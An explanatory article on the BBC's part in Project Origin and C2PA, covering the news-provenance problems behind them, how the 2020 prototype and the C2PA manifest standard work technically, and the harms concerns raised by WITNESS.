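# The BBC's role in Project Origin and the founding of the C2PA provenance coalition

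## How Project Origin began, 2018 to 2020

Project Origin was an alliance of the BBC, the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times. Its members wanted to let people check that a news item comes from the publisher it names and that nobody has altered it since. The *provenance* of a piece of media is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it. The alliance built a prototype in 2020. In February 2021, the BBC and Microsoft helped found a larger body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), to turn the idea into an open technical standard.

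When the BBC controlled the whole route to its audience, through a transmitter or its own web server, it had little need to prove where its content came from. Laura Ellis explained in *Project Origin* (2020), the post that announced the work, that once people share a clip on social media, anyone can alter it, and the altered clip still looks like the BBC's.

Forgers can also invent a clip outright. In April 2018 a video with BBC News branding showed a presenter reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. The company behind it had labelled it as fiction on YouTube, but people shared it on WhatsApp without the label, and alarmed viewers contacted the BBC, according to BBC News' *No, the BBC is not reporting the end of the world*. The BBC's press team publicly disowned the video that month. It was circulating again almost four years later, according to Check Your Fact's *Did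 BBC News Broadcast This Video Warning Of A Nuclear Attack?* (2022).

During the 2019 general election campaign, the Conservative Party ran a 15-second Facebook advert that stitched together real clips of three BBC journalists. BBC News' *General election 2019* (2019) reported that more than 100,000 users had seen it. The BBC's lawyers asked the party to remove the advert, saying it took the material out of context, but the party replied that the editing did not mislead. Facebook then took down seven adverts for breaching its intellectual property rules, as Tobitt reported in *Facebook takes down Tory election advert using ‘distorted’ BBC News footage* (2019). The BBC could get the footage removed as its copyright owner, but it had no technical means of showing viewers how the clips differed from what it had broadcast.

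Neither case needed artificial intelligence, but the BBC was already thinking about deepfakes, which are pictures, video or sound that AI has synthesised or altered to seem real. By February 2019 it had experimented in one of its reports with a deepfake of the newsreader Matthew Amroliwala speaking Mandarin, a language he does not know (Parker, *Deepfake videos menace publishers and brands*, 2019).

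### The tools, and what breaks them

Origin's engineers had five existing tools. One was the *cryptographic hash*, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The chance that two different files share a hash is effectively zero, as the BBC explained on its internet blog.

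A hash matches only an exact copy of a file. This is a serious limitation online, because the networks that deliver video routinely re-encode it to suit a viewer's screen and connection. The re-encoded video looks the same to a viewer, but its bits are different, so the hash no longer matches. The four partners discussed this problem at length in a joint 2020 conference paper, Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues' *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*.

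A hash also doesn't show who computed it, so a publisher adds a *digital signature*. Suppose the BBC signs the hash of tonight's bulletin with a secret private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash and that the hash is unchanged. A forger cannot produce the signature but can delete it, since it usually sits in the metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture and sound. Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata*, note that metadata is easy to remove and that a single changed bit invalidates the link between it and the content. In *Project Origin*, one of the BBC's own lay explanations, Jatin Aythora invited readers to think of the signature as a digital watermark that nobody can remove, which is a little misleading because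 the signature can be deleted.

A forger could still publish a key and label it "BBC". The protection against this is a *certificate*, a file in which a trusted authority vouches that a key belongs to a named organisation. Web browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a bank's real site. A certificate stays valid when people copy it, but it can't be trusted if the authority checked badly or a thief has the private key. Platforms that strip metadata will usually remove the certificate too.

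The other two tools still work after re-encoding. A *watermark* is a mark hidden in the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in an image's pixels (Ellis, *Increasing trust in content*, 2023). Microsoft's engineers described their version in *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020). It adds faint noise, tuned so that ordinary compression leaves it readable but heavier editing, such as replacing part of the picture, destroys it. But Simmons and Winograd point to attacks that use AI to strip even robust, secret watermarks automatically.

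A *fingerprint* is an approximate description of the picture or sound, which a program compares with a database of originals. YouTube's Content ID works this way when it finds a Taylor Swift song in somebody's holiday video. The fingerprint doesn't have to travel with the file, so nobody can strip it out. The check fails if the original is not in the database. A program that matches loosely enough to recognize a compressed copy might also miss a small edit that changes the meaning. Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada, speaking in Avid's *Do You Trust Me?* (2021), worried about someone taking a "not" out of a sentence.

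### Why provenance, and not education or detection

Aythora and colleagues weighed three defences against deepfakes in news. One was to teach audiences to be more sceptical. They accepted that this works, but objected that general suspicion would undo the trust broadcasters had spent decades building.

There is also some doubt about how much teaching can help people spot fakes. In a survey that the Royal Society summarised in *Digital content provenance workshop note*, participants watched a high-quality deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise among genuine videos. They were no more likely to notice something odd in the fake than in the real ones, and most could not identify it even after being warned that one video was altered. However, Burt and Horvitz (2020) cite evidence in Microsoft's announcement, *New steps to combat disinformation*, that even a short lesson helps people identify synthetic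 media. Both findings could be true if lessons help mainly with poor-quality fakes.

The partners objected to detection software because forgers can train against it. In a generative adversarial network, one model makes fakes while a second tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. Anyone with a copy of a detector can use it as the second model and train the first until its fakes pass. England and colleagues called detection "destined to fail" in the long run. Three years later, Earnshaw, Dupras and MacCormack (2023), in *Fighting Misinformation with Authenticated C2PA Provenance Metadata*, expected detectors in general use to last only weeks.

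This forecast came from people who were building the alternative, and it applies most strongly to a detector that forgers can get hold of. The partners still supported work on detection. The BBC sat on the steering group that launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Facebook and Amazon's cloud business in 2019. In September 2020, on the same day that it announced the technology for Origin, Microsoft released Video Authenticator, a detector it described as helpful in the short run. The BBC has since built its own detector, which it keeps in-house. Bayliss (2025) reports in *Deepfake detection for journalism* that the detector draws on more than a million examples of partially manipulated images and that BBC journalists have been testing it.

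Provenance checking is narrower, but a computer can determine exactly whether a particular publisher signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Aythora and colleagues stressed that passing this check does not show that the story is true, and they called provenance one part of a wider solution. Its biggest gap is that viewers learn almost nothing from checking an unsigned file, and in 2020 nearly every file was unsigned. A check would not have exposed the nuclear war video, for instance. A missing BBC signature means little until the BBC signs nearly everything it publishes and viewers know that it does.

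### Three projects and a workshop

Origin grew out of three efforts. One was a joint provenance project between the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, which MacCormack traced to a dinner conversation with the BBC's chief technology officer. In a strategy job at the Canadian broadcaster, MacCormack had been asking how synthetic media would affect an organisation that depends on people believing it. A forger could exploit the broadcaster's signs of legitimacy by faking a familiar presenter on a familiar set. The project carried out user research and produced a browser extension that compared audio fingerprints of the original programme with whatever was playing in the browser. This method suits clips that a platform has already compressed. Because it compared only the sound, it would presumably have missed new pictures over an untouched soundtrack.

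Microsoft's effort began after the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. Eric Horvitz, who later became the company's chief scientific officer, had shown several deepfakes of political leaders to the director of a major news organisation, who asked what could be done. In the account that Microsoft published in February 2021, Horvitz describes sketching an answer soon afterwards that combined watermarks, strong security, and a store of the changes that publishers would allow. He then recruited specialists in signal processing, hardware security and shared ledgers. Their goal was "glass-to-glass", meaning that what reached a camera's sensor should appear faithfully on the viewer's screen. Their design became AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance), which the partners later used to build the Origin prototype.

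The New York Times approached the matter from the reader's side. Its News Provenance Project began in July 2019, as Ivancsics and Ghosh, two fellows who worked on it, recorded. With IBM's help the team made a mock social media feed in which each news photograph carried its caption, date, place and history, stored on a blockchain. They also interviewed 34 news consumers in three rounds. Nieman Lab's *Here’s how The New York Times tested blockchain* (2020) gives the findings:

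- People tended to accept almost any image at first glance. When they doubted a post, it was usually because of a slanted caption or headline.
- A checkmark alone did not convince them, and they preferred the word "sourced" to "verified".
- Several pictures of the same event persuaded them better than one picture's editing history.
- If a publisher attached a provenance signal to something that turned out to be wrong, a reader might not trust the signal again.

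Thirty-four interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. Still, the third finding was awkward for engineers whose whole plan was to record a file's history.

The groups met largely through the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that funds joint research into good practice. At the end of May 2019, it co-hosted a workshop with the BBC and the human rights organisation WITNESS in the Council Chamber of the BBC's Old Broadcasting House in London. Ellis co-wrote the workshop report, *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019), which lists all four future partners among the participants, along with Facebook, Twitter and Agence France-Presse. In one session, participants discussed how news organisations could agree on common tools to signal that their output is genuine, how platforms would check those signals,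 and whether anyone wanted such a system at that scale. One possible next step was a project to standardise ways of confirming provenance. Aythora and colleagues later singled out this meeting as notable in bringing the groups together.

MacCormack describes another dinner, with Aythora, then the BBC's chief architect, and Marc Lavallee, who ran research and development at the Times. They decided that if their three organisations could not start a project together, nobody could. The name "Project Origin" was public by 5 December 2019, when seven international public broadcasters, including the BBC World Service, promised to work together on verification tools. DW's *DG7 launch project against disinformation* (2019) credits the project to CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and the BBC, and does not mention Microsoft.

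### The announcement of March 2020

The BBC's own announcement followed on 4 March 2020. Ellis, its head of technology forecasting, wrote that a team from two departments, Technology Strategy and Architecture and Research & Development, was working with outside partners on a way to mark content indelibly when it was published. Journalists, audiences and machines would all be able to read the mark, and platforms could use it to flag or even remove suspect items automatically. The mark had to withstand harmless changes such as compression and resizing. The team hoped to test its first solutions that summer.

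Ellis acknowledged problems that engineering would not solve. Marking stories takes effort, and the BBC did not know how it would affect newsroom workflows. Marking only sensitive stories would take less work, but audiences might then see unmarked stories as less than genuine.

Lavallee warned that the same difficulty could arise between publishers, in a two-tier system where only large organisations have the signals and small ones look suspect by comparison. Sam Gregory of WITNESS raised the concern on behalf of journalists who take risks under hostile governments and cannot safely reveal where their footage came from. In Ellis's *Project Origin* (2021), a post written a year after the announcement, Gregory warns that the burden of proof could grow for those with the fewest resources to meet it.

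The partners' answer was a neutral signal, meaning that the display should not imply distrust when a check finds no provenance record. They also wanted a recognised organisation to be able to vouch for footage without giving details of its source. The neutral signal suits the early years, when almost nothing carries a mark. It gets harder to sustain as the BBC marks more content, because viewers then have more reason to question an item it has not marked.

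Microsoft's role was public by July 2020. The EBU (2020), the association of European public broadcasters, named all four partners when it reported that the Trusted News Initiative would engage with Origin's technology. The BBC had started the initiative so that publishers and platforms could warn each other about dangerous falsehoods. The joint conference paper has 25 authors, including 16 from Microsoft and six from the BBC: Aythora, Ellis, Nigel Earnshaw, Charlie Halford, Sinead O'Brien and Judy Parnall. Ellis thanks the same BBC colleagues and Jamie Angus in the anniversary post.

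### 2018, 2019 or 2020?

Published accounts disagree about when Project Origin began. The BBC wrote in about spring 2022 that it had begun the project with the other three partners in 2018. Parnall and Halford's *Origin media provenance summit* (2024) quotes MacCormack giving the same year. But MacCormack wrote in a 2023 paper with Earnshaw and Dupras that the four teams came together in 2019, and C2PA also gives 2019 as the founding year. Horvitz wrote in February 2021 that the four had set up Origin "last year".

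The safest year to give for the four-member alliance is 2020, Horvitz's date, when the project launched publicly and Microsoft's name appeared beside the other three. A BBC page gives 2018, which cannot be right for the whole alliance because Microsoft's work began only after Davos in 2019. The same page also dates the founding of C2PA to 2020, a year too early. At most, 2018 fits the first conversations between the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, but MacCormack's account of the dinners does not date them. The London workshop and the first public use of the name Project Origin were both in 2019.

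## How the 2020 Project Origin prototype worked

Microsoft's AMP did most of the work in the Origin prototype. It keeps a signed record of each item that a publisher releases, so that a viewer's browser can check a video against the record wherever the video is playing. Suppose the BBC publishes a ten-minute report about a flood. In the sequence that England and colleagues set out, the BBC would:

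1. compress the report into several versions of different quality, to suit different screens and connections;
2. give the report an identifier and hide it in the soundtrack as a watermark;
3. divide each version into chunks and hash every chunk;
4. list the hashes in a *manifest*, the signed package of provenance statements about one piece of media, add details such as the title and the publisher's name, and sign it with the BBC's private key;
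5. register the manifest's hash on a shared ledger, upload the manifest itself to a database, and publish the video.

Hashing the file in chunks lets the browser check each part before playing it. A single hash of the whole file would not suit streaming, because players start after a few seconds of downloading, viewers skip around, and the quality can change partway through. In the simplest scheme, each chunk is a fixed length, such as 256 kilobytes.

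Microsoft wrote a browser extension for viewers that hashed the chunks of a video and searched the database for a manifest listing them. If it found one, it checked the BBC's signature and the ledger entry and showed a green tick, which the viewer could click for details. The extension had to download a second copy of the video to get chunks of the right size. When England and colleagues timed the database on four YouTube videos, reading a manifest took about a third of a second and writing one took 6 to 48 seconds.

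Microsoft's engineers set up a separate certificate system to tie each signing key to its owner. The alliance would issue each publisher a certificate, and the publisher could then issue certificates to its newsrooms or journalists.

### What the ledger adds, and who would run it

The BBC's signature proves who issued the manifest. AMP also uses a ledger, a shared list that members can add to but can't delete from. For each manifest, the ledger stores a hash, a copyright line and the publisher's signature, and it issues a signed receipt. Anyone with the manifest, the receipt and the ledger's public key can check that the entry exists without contacting the ledger.

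The ledger's main benefit is probably a reliable record of the order in which manifests were registered. AMP can't stop two publishers from signing the same footage, so a forger could register the BBC's flood report as their own. England and colleagues suggested that players might consider only the oldest manifest for a video, which works best with a record that nobody can backdate. This rule protects the BBC if it registers its report on publication. It could work against an eyewitness who posts a video without registering it, because the first person to copy and register the video would look like its source. The ledger also stops publishers from quietly removing their own entries. If the BBC withdraws a manifest, it has to add an entry revoking it, and the original entry stays.

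On its public page for the project, Microsoft promised a ledger with "no single controlling entity". A consortium of publishers would vote on new members and software changes, while a cloud operator such as Microsoft's Azure would run the computers. The BBC pointed out on its internet blog that because the members know each other, the ledger doesn't need the energy-intensive computation behind many cryptocurrencies. Protected areas inside Intel processors would keep the operator from tampering with entries. This shifts some of the trust to Intel, and England and colleagues listed flaws in those protected areas among the threats to the system. They left the consortium's rules for later.

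The engineers planned for a billion new entries a day, or about 11,600 a second, and the ledger handled at least 30,000 a second in every configuration they tried. They estimated that the public Ethereum blockchain handled about 15 a second.

The engineers' storage estimate looks too low, though. They assumed that 10,000 publishers would each upload a hundred ten-minute clips a day and that each clip would exist in a hundred versions. They put the index of all the chunks at 1.4 terabytes, but that figure covers only a year of original clips. With all the versions, the index would be a hundred times bigger, about 140 terabytes. The engineers had already noted that they could split the index across several machines, so the error affects the cost more than the feasibility.

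### One clip, four outcomes

If somebody reposts the BBC's file unchanged, every chunk matches and the green tick appears, whichever account posted it. The tick would also appear beside a false caption, such as one that says the flood happened in another country, because the file is the same. To catch the error, the viewer would have to open the manifest and notice that the title or date didn't match the caption.

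Large platforms usually alter the files uploaded to them. Microsoft demonstrated its extension on YouTube, but its tools could make manifests for videos already on the site, so the engineers presumably hashed the versions YouTube was serving. That would have avoided the harder problem of tracking a video through recompression.

When a platform recompresses the report, none of the chunk hashes match. A cooperative platform can fix this by signing a manifest for the new version that points back to the BBC's manifest. AMP does not check that the new version is faithful. A dishonest platform could therefore register a doctored video as a plain copy, but its signature would show who was responsible.

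If the platform doesn't cooperate, the player looks for the watermark, which carries the report's identifier and the web address of the BBC's own provenance service, where the player can find the original record. By 2021 England and colleagues had built this watermark for sound only and left pictures to future research. Their four test videos scored between −0.74 and −1.51 on a distortion scale from 0 (none) to −4, and the team reported no audible distortion in preliminary experiments. They gave no figures for how often the watermark survives a platform's recompression, which matters more than distortion for this purpose.

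The BBC's own extension compared audio fingerprints instead. This comparison can give a percentage similarity, which an undated page on the BBC's early thinking suggests might help in judging whether an item is intact. However, somebody has to decide what percentage counts as the same report, and a ten-minute report with one word removed is still about 99.9% the same. Aythora and colleagues gave no error rates for the extension.

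If a forger changes what a minister says in the flood report, the hashes no longer match. Ordinary recompression has the same effect, so a mismatch can't distinguish forgery from recompression. Aythora and colleagues acknowledged that cruder tricks, such as slowing a video down or reordering its frames, can be technically very similar to harmless edits.

That leaves the watermark, which is meant to break only under heavier editing, to tell the two apart. Like the BBC's fingerprints, it covers only the sound, so it would not detect replaced pictures. A forger might also be able to copy the BBC's watermark onto invented audio, because anyone can read it and its signature covers only the identifier and the web address, not the sound around them. The player would detect this only if it also compared the audio with the original.

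BBC descriptions of the watermark also conflict. On the page about its early thinking, the BBC wants a watermark that survives manipulation, so that it could trace altered copies. The BBC's *Emerging technologies and their potential impact on the communications industry* (2020), a submission to the regulator Ofcom, describes one that degrades when somebody manipulates the content. Both designs have drawbacks. A robust watermark stays on the forgery, which a poorly designed player might then label as authentic, while a fragile one disappears and leaves the forgery looking like any other unregistered video.

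No publisher would have registered the fake nuclear war bulletin of 2018, so the extension would find no manifest or watermark. It would leave its icon blank, which was the neutral signal the partners wanted.

The player can't distinguish a forgery that has lost its watermark from a genuine video that never had one. If one video in a thousand had a manifest, a warning for missing provenance would appear on the other 999, nearly all of them genuine. Viewers would either learn to ignore the warning or start to distrust local newspapers and eyewitnesses. England and colleagues expected that pointing out missing authentication would make sense only once most media carried it.

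Some of the publicity promised more than this. In a lay explanation, Aythora looked forward to an automated warning of manipulated or fake media if publishers and platforms adopted the technology widely. Microsoft's public page showed a red seal alongside the green one. In its technical explanation, Microsoft said only that a warning may appear if a video does not match its manifest. The player can give this warning only if it still has the right manifest to compare, for instance because the manifest is attached to the file. If a forger deletes the manifest, the player shows the blank icon instead.

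Later evidence supports the partners' caution. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) found that incomplete or invalid provenance information led some people to disbelieve honest media. Participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the media itself. This finding concerns flawed records rather than missing ones, so it supports the neutral signal only indirectly.

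### Who built what

In September 2020 the BBC told Ofcom that the prototype was still under development and that using ledgers against disinformation was experimental. The parts were at very different stages:

| Part | Partner | Stage in 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest tools, database and ledger | Microsoft | Working, with speed tests |
| Audio watermark | Microsoft | Working, with distortion tests on four videos |
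| Watermarks for pictures and video | Microsoft | Proposal |
| Extension that matches hashes | Microsoft | Working demonstration on YouTube |
| Modified Edge browser, for manifests inside the video file | Microsoft | Working experiment |
| Extension that matches audio fingerprints | BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada | Working, but separate from AMP |
| Research with readers | The New York Times | Complete for news photographs |
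| Consortium to govern the ledger | All four | Proposal |
| Signals inside social media apps | Platforms | Proposal |

The Times's contribution was meant to shape what viewers would see. According to Nieman Lab, its researchers thought provenance information would most help people who trust the media but lack the basic digital skills to judge a post, and confident readers who would like more context. Aythora and colleagues concluded from this work that familiar details, such as a date, a place and related photographs, build more trust than descriptions of a technical process. Microsoft's extension didn't yet reflect this. It showed a green tick first, although the Times's interviewees had found a checkmark unconvincing on its own, and viewers had to click to see the details.

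### The limits the partners set

Origin covered only the route from publication to the viewer's screen. It left out broadcast networks and publishers' own sites, which the publishers already controlled. It also did not track footage from the camera to the newsroom. The publisher would vouch for that stage under its usual editorial standards, while Adobe and others worked on a technical record of it.

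Aythora and colleagues also did not design the prototype to detect deepfakes or judge whether a report was true, so a mistaken report signed by the BBC would get the same green tick as a correct one.

They also said that Origin was not a rights-management system and that they were not concerned about people harmlessly sharing genuine content. England and colleagues admitted that somebody could use AMP to control copying, but argued that the receipts work against this because anyone can verify them independently. They said they did not intend to change that.

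AMP had features that could help a recognised organisation vouch for footage from sources who must stay hidden. A broadcaster could sign everything centrally instead of giving each journalist a certificate. It could also put a hash of sensitive details in the manifest and keep the details private. These features help a source who can reach the BBC much more than a freelance journalist with no organisation behind them.

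The partners insisted that provenance must not become a barrier to entry for small publishers. AMP gave publishers signing tools to run on their own computers, and a cloud service that would make the manifest for those willing to upload their video. A small newsroom would still have to obtain a certificate and add signing to its routine.

Even a publisher that did all this would reach few viewers without the platforms. A browser extension works only for people who install it, and it can't add a signal to a social media app on a phone. Microsoft's engineers found that an extension could not easily show which of several videos on a page had passed the check. They built a mock social network and a mock news site to show how the signal could look beside each video. A real platform would have to add that display, keep manifests attached to files and sign its recompressed copies. Facebook, Google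 and Twitter were not members of the alliance, and the partners hoped that an open standard would persuade such companies to take part.

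## The founding of C2PA in 2021 and the standard it wrote

On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to write the open standard that Origin's partners hoped the platforms would adopt. Arm and Intel design computer chips, and Truepic makes software that records provenance when someone takes a photograph. The BBC was the only news organisation among the six.

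C2PA merged the technical work of two groups. Origin had concentrated on news, from publication to the viewer's screen. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter started in 2019, was building tools for creators to claim authorship of their work and show its history. According to Simmons and Winograd, Adobe's specifications dealt mainly with still images and Microsoft's almost entirely with video. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) said it would take over the technical standards, while Origin and the CAI would continue with prototypes, education and promoting adoption in their own communities.

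Two incompatible systems would have caused problems for newsrooms and platforms. News videos often include still photographs, so a video's recorded history could have ended wherever material moved between systems. A platform that accepts uploads from anyone would have had to support both. Simmons and Winograd compare this with the early days of copy protection for web video, when devices had to support every major vendor's system and distributors needed a separate version of each video for each system.

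C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that gives standards groups a ready-made legal structure. Judy Parnall, the BBC's head of standards and industry, explained in OpenUK's *Case study* (2022) that setting up a standards body from scratch could easily take a year of legal work, and the project would lose momentum. Members sign an agreement not to charge for any intellectual property they put into the standard. A small publisher can therefore use the standard without paying a licence fee, but still has to pay for certificates and staff time.

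Origin's other two news partners, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times, were not founders of C2PA. CBC/Radio-Canada and Twitter had joined by January 2022, according to C2PA (2022), and the Times was a member by May 2024. The Times's tie to Origin was also looser by then. IPTC (2023), the news industry's standards body, listed Microsoft, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as Origin's steering committee and noted that the Times took part through its research and development department.

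C2PA was founded in February 2021, though some BBC pages wrongly date it to 2019 or 2020. Ellis wrote on 15 March 2021 that the BBC had teamed up with the other five founders "last month", which agrees with the founding announcement. The 2019 date probably comes from confusing C2PA with the CAI or Project Origin.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA released a draft of its standard in September 2021 and version 1.0 on 26 January 2022. Simmons and Winograd attribute this speed to the specifications and prototypes that Adobe and Microsoft already had.

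Halford explained the draft for the BBC in *Fighting misinformation*. One problem he wanted it to address was old footage used out of context, such as a ten-year-old video of one country's election presented as a recent election in another.

Suppose the BBC publishes a photograph of a flood. Its software first writes a set of *assertions*, single statements about the picture. One might give the date, another the place, and a third the fact that an editor brightened the picture in a named program. Many assertions reuse existing formats, such as EXIF, which nearly every digital camera uses to record its settings. Anyone can alter ordinary EXIF data without leaving a trace. Halford argued that C2PA ties this information to one particular file and shows who vouches for it.

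One assertion, the *binding*, is compulsory. It holds a hash of the file's content. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so adding it would change the hash. To avoid this, the software skips the bytes that the manifest will occupy when it computes the hash, and records which bytes it skipped.

The software then hashes every assertion and lists the hashes in a *claim*, along with details such as the file's format and the name of the program that made the claim. The BBC signs only the claim. This protects the assertions too, because changing an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one listed in the claim.

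Earnshaw and colleagues set out four steps for a *validator*, the program that checks a manifest for the viewer:

1. Find the manifest in the file and extract it.
2. Check the signature, and trace the signer's certificate back to an authority that the validator trusts.
3. Hash the file's content and compare the result with the binding.
4. Hash the assertions and compare the results with the claim.

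If the photograph passes, the viewer knows that the BBC made these statements about this picture and that nobody has changed the picture or the statements since. As with Origin, passing does not prove that the statements are true, and version 1.0 does not let validators present them as true.

If the picture fails the third step, somebody may have altered it, or the manifest may belong to a different file. The validator can't distinguish between these cases, so it has to reject the manifest. The original date in a manifest would expose the deception in Halford's election video only if nobody had deleted the manifest and the viewer opened it.

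### Edited material

Several people or organisations often handle a photograph or clip before the public sees it. When an editor puts a signed file into a new work, C2PA calls that file an *ingredient*. The editing software copies the ingredient's manifest into the new file and adds a new manifest that refers to it. If the BBC builds a flood report from an agency's clip and a freelance's photograph, the finished report can carry one manifest each from the agency, the freelance and the BBC.

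The validator starts with the newest manifest. It can confirm that the agency's manifest is intact but can't compare it with the agency's original clip, because the report contains only the edited version. Version 1.0 also instructs validators not to check whether an ingredient's signer is on their trust list. The viewer's trust in the last signer extends to the ingredients.

The viewer therefore has to trust that the BBC used the agency's clip fairly. A dishonest editor could attach the agency's genuine manifest to a doctored clip, and the result would pass validation if the editor signed it with a certificate that the validator accepts. The chain of manifests is most useful, then, to people who already trust the final publisher and want to know where its material came from.

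### Checking a video while it streams

For streamed video, C2PA hashes the file in chunks, as Origin did. If the publisher listed every chunk's hash in the manifest, the player would have to download the whole list before it could check anything. For a programme with 1,024 chunks, the list would be 32,768 bytes, at 32 bytes per hash.

C2PA uses a *hash tree* (also called a Merkle tree) instead. The publisher's software hashes all 1,024 chunks, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair to get 512 new ones. It repeats this to get 256, then 128, until after ten rounds a single hash is left. This hash, the root, takes up 32 bytes in the signed manifest.

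To check the first chunk, the player hashes it and combines the result with the hash of the second chunk, its *sibling*. It then combines that result with the next sibling hash up the tree, and so on until it reaches the root. If the final result matches the root in the manifest, the chunk is genuine. Each chunk arrives with one sibling hash for each of the ten levels, 320 bytes in total, so the player can check it without any of the other chunks.

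Over the whole programme, the tree's sibling hashes total 327,680 bytes, ten times the size of the plain list. But the tree gives the publisher a fast start, and the data per chunk grows slowly, since doubling the programme's length adds only one hash per chunk. Publishers can also compromise, because the manifest may hold any row of the tree. If it holds the row of 32 hashes (1,024 bytes), each chunk needs only five sibling hashes.

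The binding also deals with slowing a video down and reordering it, two crude tricks that had worried Origin's designers. The hashes cover the parts of the file that set the playback speed, and the player must warn the viewer if chunks arrive in an unexpected order.

A publisher can't compute the root until it has every chunk, so one tree can't cover a live broadcast in progress. Simmons and Winograd later proposed signing a live programme in successive segments, each a little behind the broadcast.

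### What changed from Origin's design

Origin's prototype had relied on a database of manifests and a shared ledger. C2PA put the manifest in the file itself and used certificates to identify the signer. Publishers could start without a consortium to run a ledger, and a validator could check most files without looking anything up. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that embedding the manifest is convenient but adds no security. A publisher can also store it separately, for instance in a file with the same name and the extension ".c2pa".

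This was probably a good choice for a standard that unrelated companies have to adopt, but it gave up the ledger's shared record of who registered what first. A C2PA signer can get a trusted time-stamp, which proves that the signature existed by a certain date and keeps the manifest valid after the signer's certificate expires. However, time-stamps are optional, and C2PA has no shared list to search for an earlier claim to the same footage. If a thief strips the BBC's manifest from the flood report and signs the video as their own, the validator finds only the thief's manifest.

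The first version of the standard also lacked an approved way to use watermarks, which Origin had used. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints *soft bindings*. Version 1.0 provided a place to record them but required them to use a method from C2PA's approved list, and C2PA had not yet approved any. Parnall says the BBC aimed to be able to trace where content came from even after somebody strips its metadata, which requires such a link.

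### Re-encoding and trust lists

Re-encoding breaks a C2PA binding just as it broke Origin's chunk hashes. Earnshaw and colleagues describe a remedy called *endorsement* for cases such as a direct feed from a broadcaster to a social media platform. The BBC would give the platform a signed endorsement containing the platform's public key. The platform would re-encode the flood report and sign a manifest for the new version, including the BBC's manifest as an ingredient and the endorsement as an assertion. A validator could then see that the BBC had agreed to this kind of technical change.

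In AMP, a platform could sign a manifest for its own copy without showing that the publisher had agreed. Endorsement shows that agreement, but like AMP it doesn't check that the new version is faithful to the original. It also doesn't help when a viewer reposts a clip on a platform that the BBC has not endorsed.

The standard's treatment of endorsement also changed between versions. Version 1.0's rules for validators have no step for checking an endorsement. C2PA added one in version 1.1, but the contents list of version 2.0, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, no longer shows it.

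C2PA also left others to decide which authorities' certificates a validator should accept, though the standard requires each validator to have a list. Halford expected a range of certificate issuers to grow up around the standard. Earnshaw and colleagues gave the further reason that different groups of users have different needs. They warned developers against simply borrowing the lists that web browsers use. Those lists help establish that a site controls its web address, not that its owner is a news publisher.

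This spared C2PA from deciding who counts as a journalist. It also meant that one program could accept a photograph with a valid BBC signature while another showed it as coming from an unknown signer. News publishers later drew up their own trust list.

### What the BBC contributed

The evidence supports a substantial role for the BBC's research department in creating the standard, but not the leading role that OpenUK's summary gives it. Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol chaired the technical working group and Microsoft's Andrew Jenks chaired C2PA. Parnall herself says the team relied on earlier work by Adobe.

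The BBC's clearest contribution was to bring in the needs of news publishers. C2PA took its requirements from both Origin and the CAI, as IPTC recorded, and the BBC helped write Origin's. Parnall describes an active BBC team of eight that worked on requirements, set up a user experience group and ran trials from both creators' and audiences' points of view.

BBC engineers also joined the technical working groups, where they focused on how broadcasters distribute programmes. They wrote basic programs that generate manifests and worked with other members to make sure that one organisation's software could check another's files. Such tests find places where engineers have interpreted the specification differently. By 2023 the BBC was building a fuller demonstrator in its own laboratory. Earnshaw and colleagues do not say which parts of the specification, if any, BBC staff drafted.

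The BBC also had a say in the coalition's direction. It was on the steering committee when version 1.0 came out and was still a member in May 2024, when the committee had eight members and C2PA had grown to 120 companies.

### The objection from WITNESS

Sam Gregory had warned Origin's partners that provenance could increase the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. The warning mattered more for C2PA, because a standard in cameras, editing software and social media could reach almost everyone. A protester, for example, might film police violence on an old phone that can't make manifests. If newsrooms and platforms came to expect a manifest, the protester's footage would look less reliable than signed footage from the police.

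WITNESS joined C2PA at the start and tried to change its design. In *WITNESS and the C2PA Harms and Misuse Assessment Process*, Gregory (2021) argued that provenance must remain optional and must not depend on revealing one's identity. He also wanted C2PA to resist any move by governments or platforms to make it compulsory, in law or in practice. C2PA's guiding principles, as quoted in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, partly met these demands by stating that the specifications "MUST NOT require identity" of anyone who makes a statement about a file.

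C2PA also set up a task force, with WITNESS as co-chair, for *harms modelling*, which means working out how the standard might hurt people and what to do about it. The task force consulted people in several regions. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, from December 2021, lists a response to each harm identified by then. By 2025 the task force's assessment covered 38 possible harms, including surveillance and the exclusion of people with old devices.

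One of the main responses is *redaction*. If an activist sends the BBC a signed video whose manifest says where it was filmed, the BBC can delete the location when it uses the video as an ingredient, then sign a new manifest. The activist's signature remains valid because it covers a list of the assertions' hashes, not the assertions themselves. The new manifest must record what kind of information the BBC removed, and nobody may redact the history of edits.

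Redaction protects only the new copy, and the activist's original file still contains the location. *Due Diligence Actions* also acknowledges that a watermark or fingerprint could lead from the redacted video back to a stored manifest that contains the location. C2PA recommends that creators be able to choose whether to use such stores and be able to delete manifests from them.

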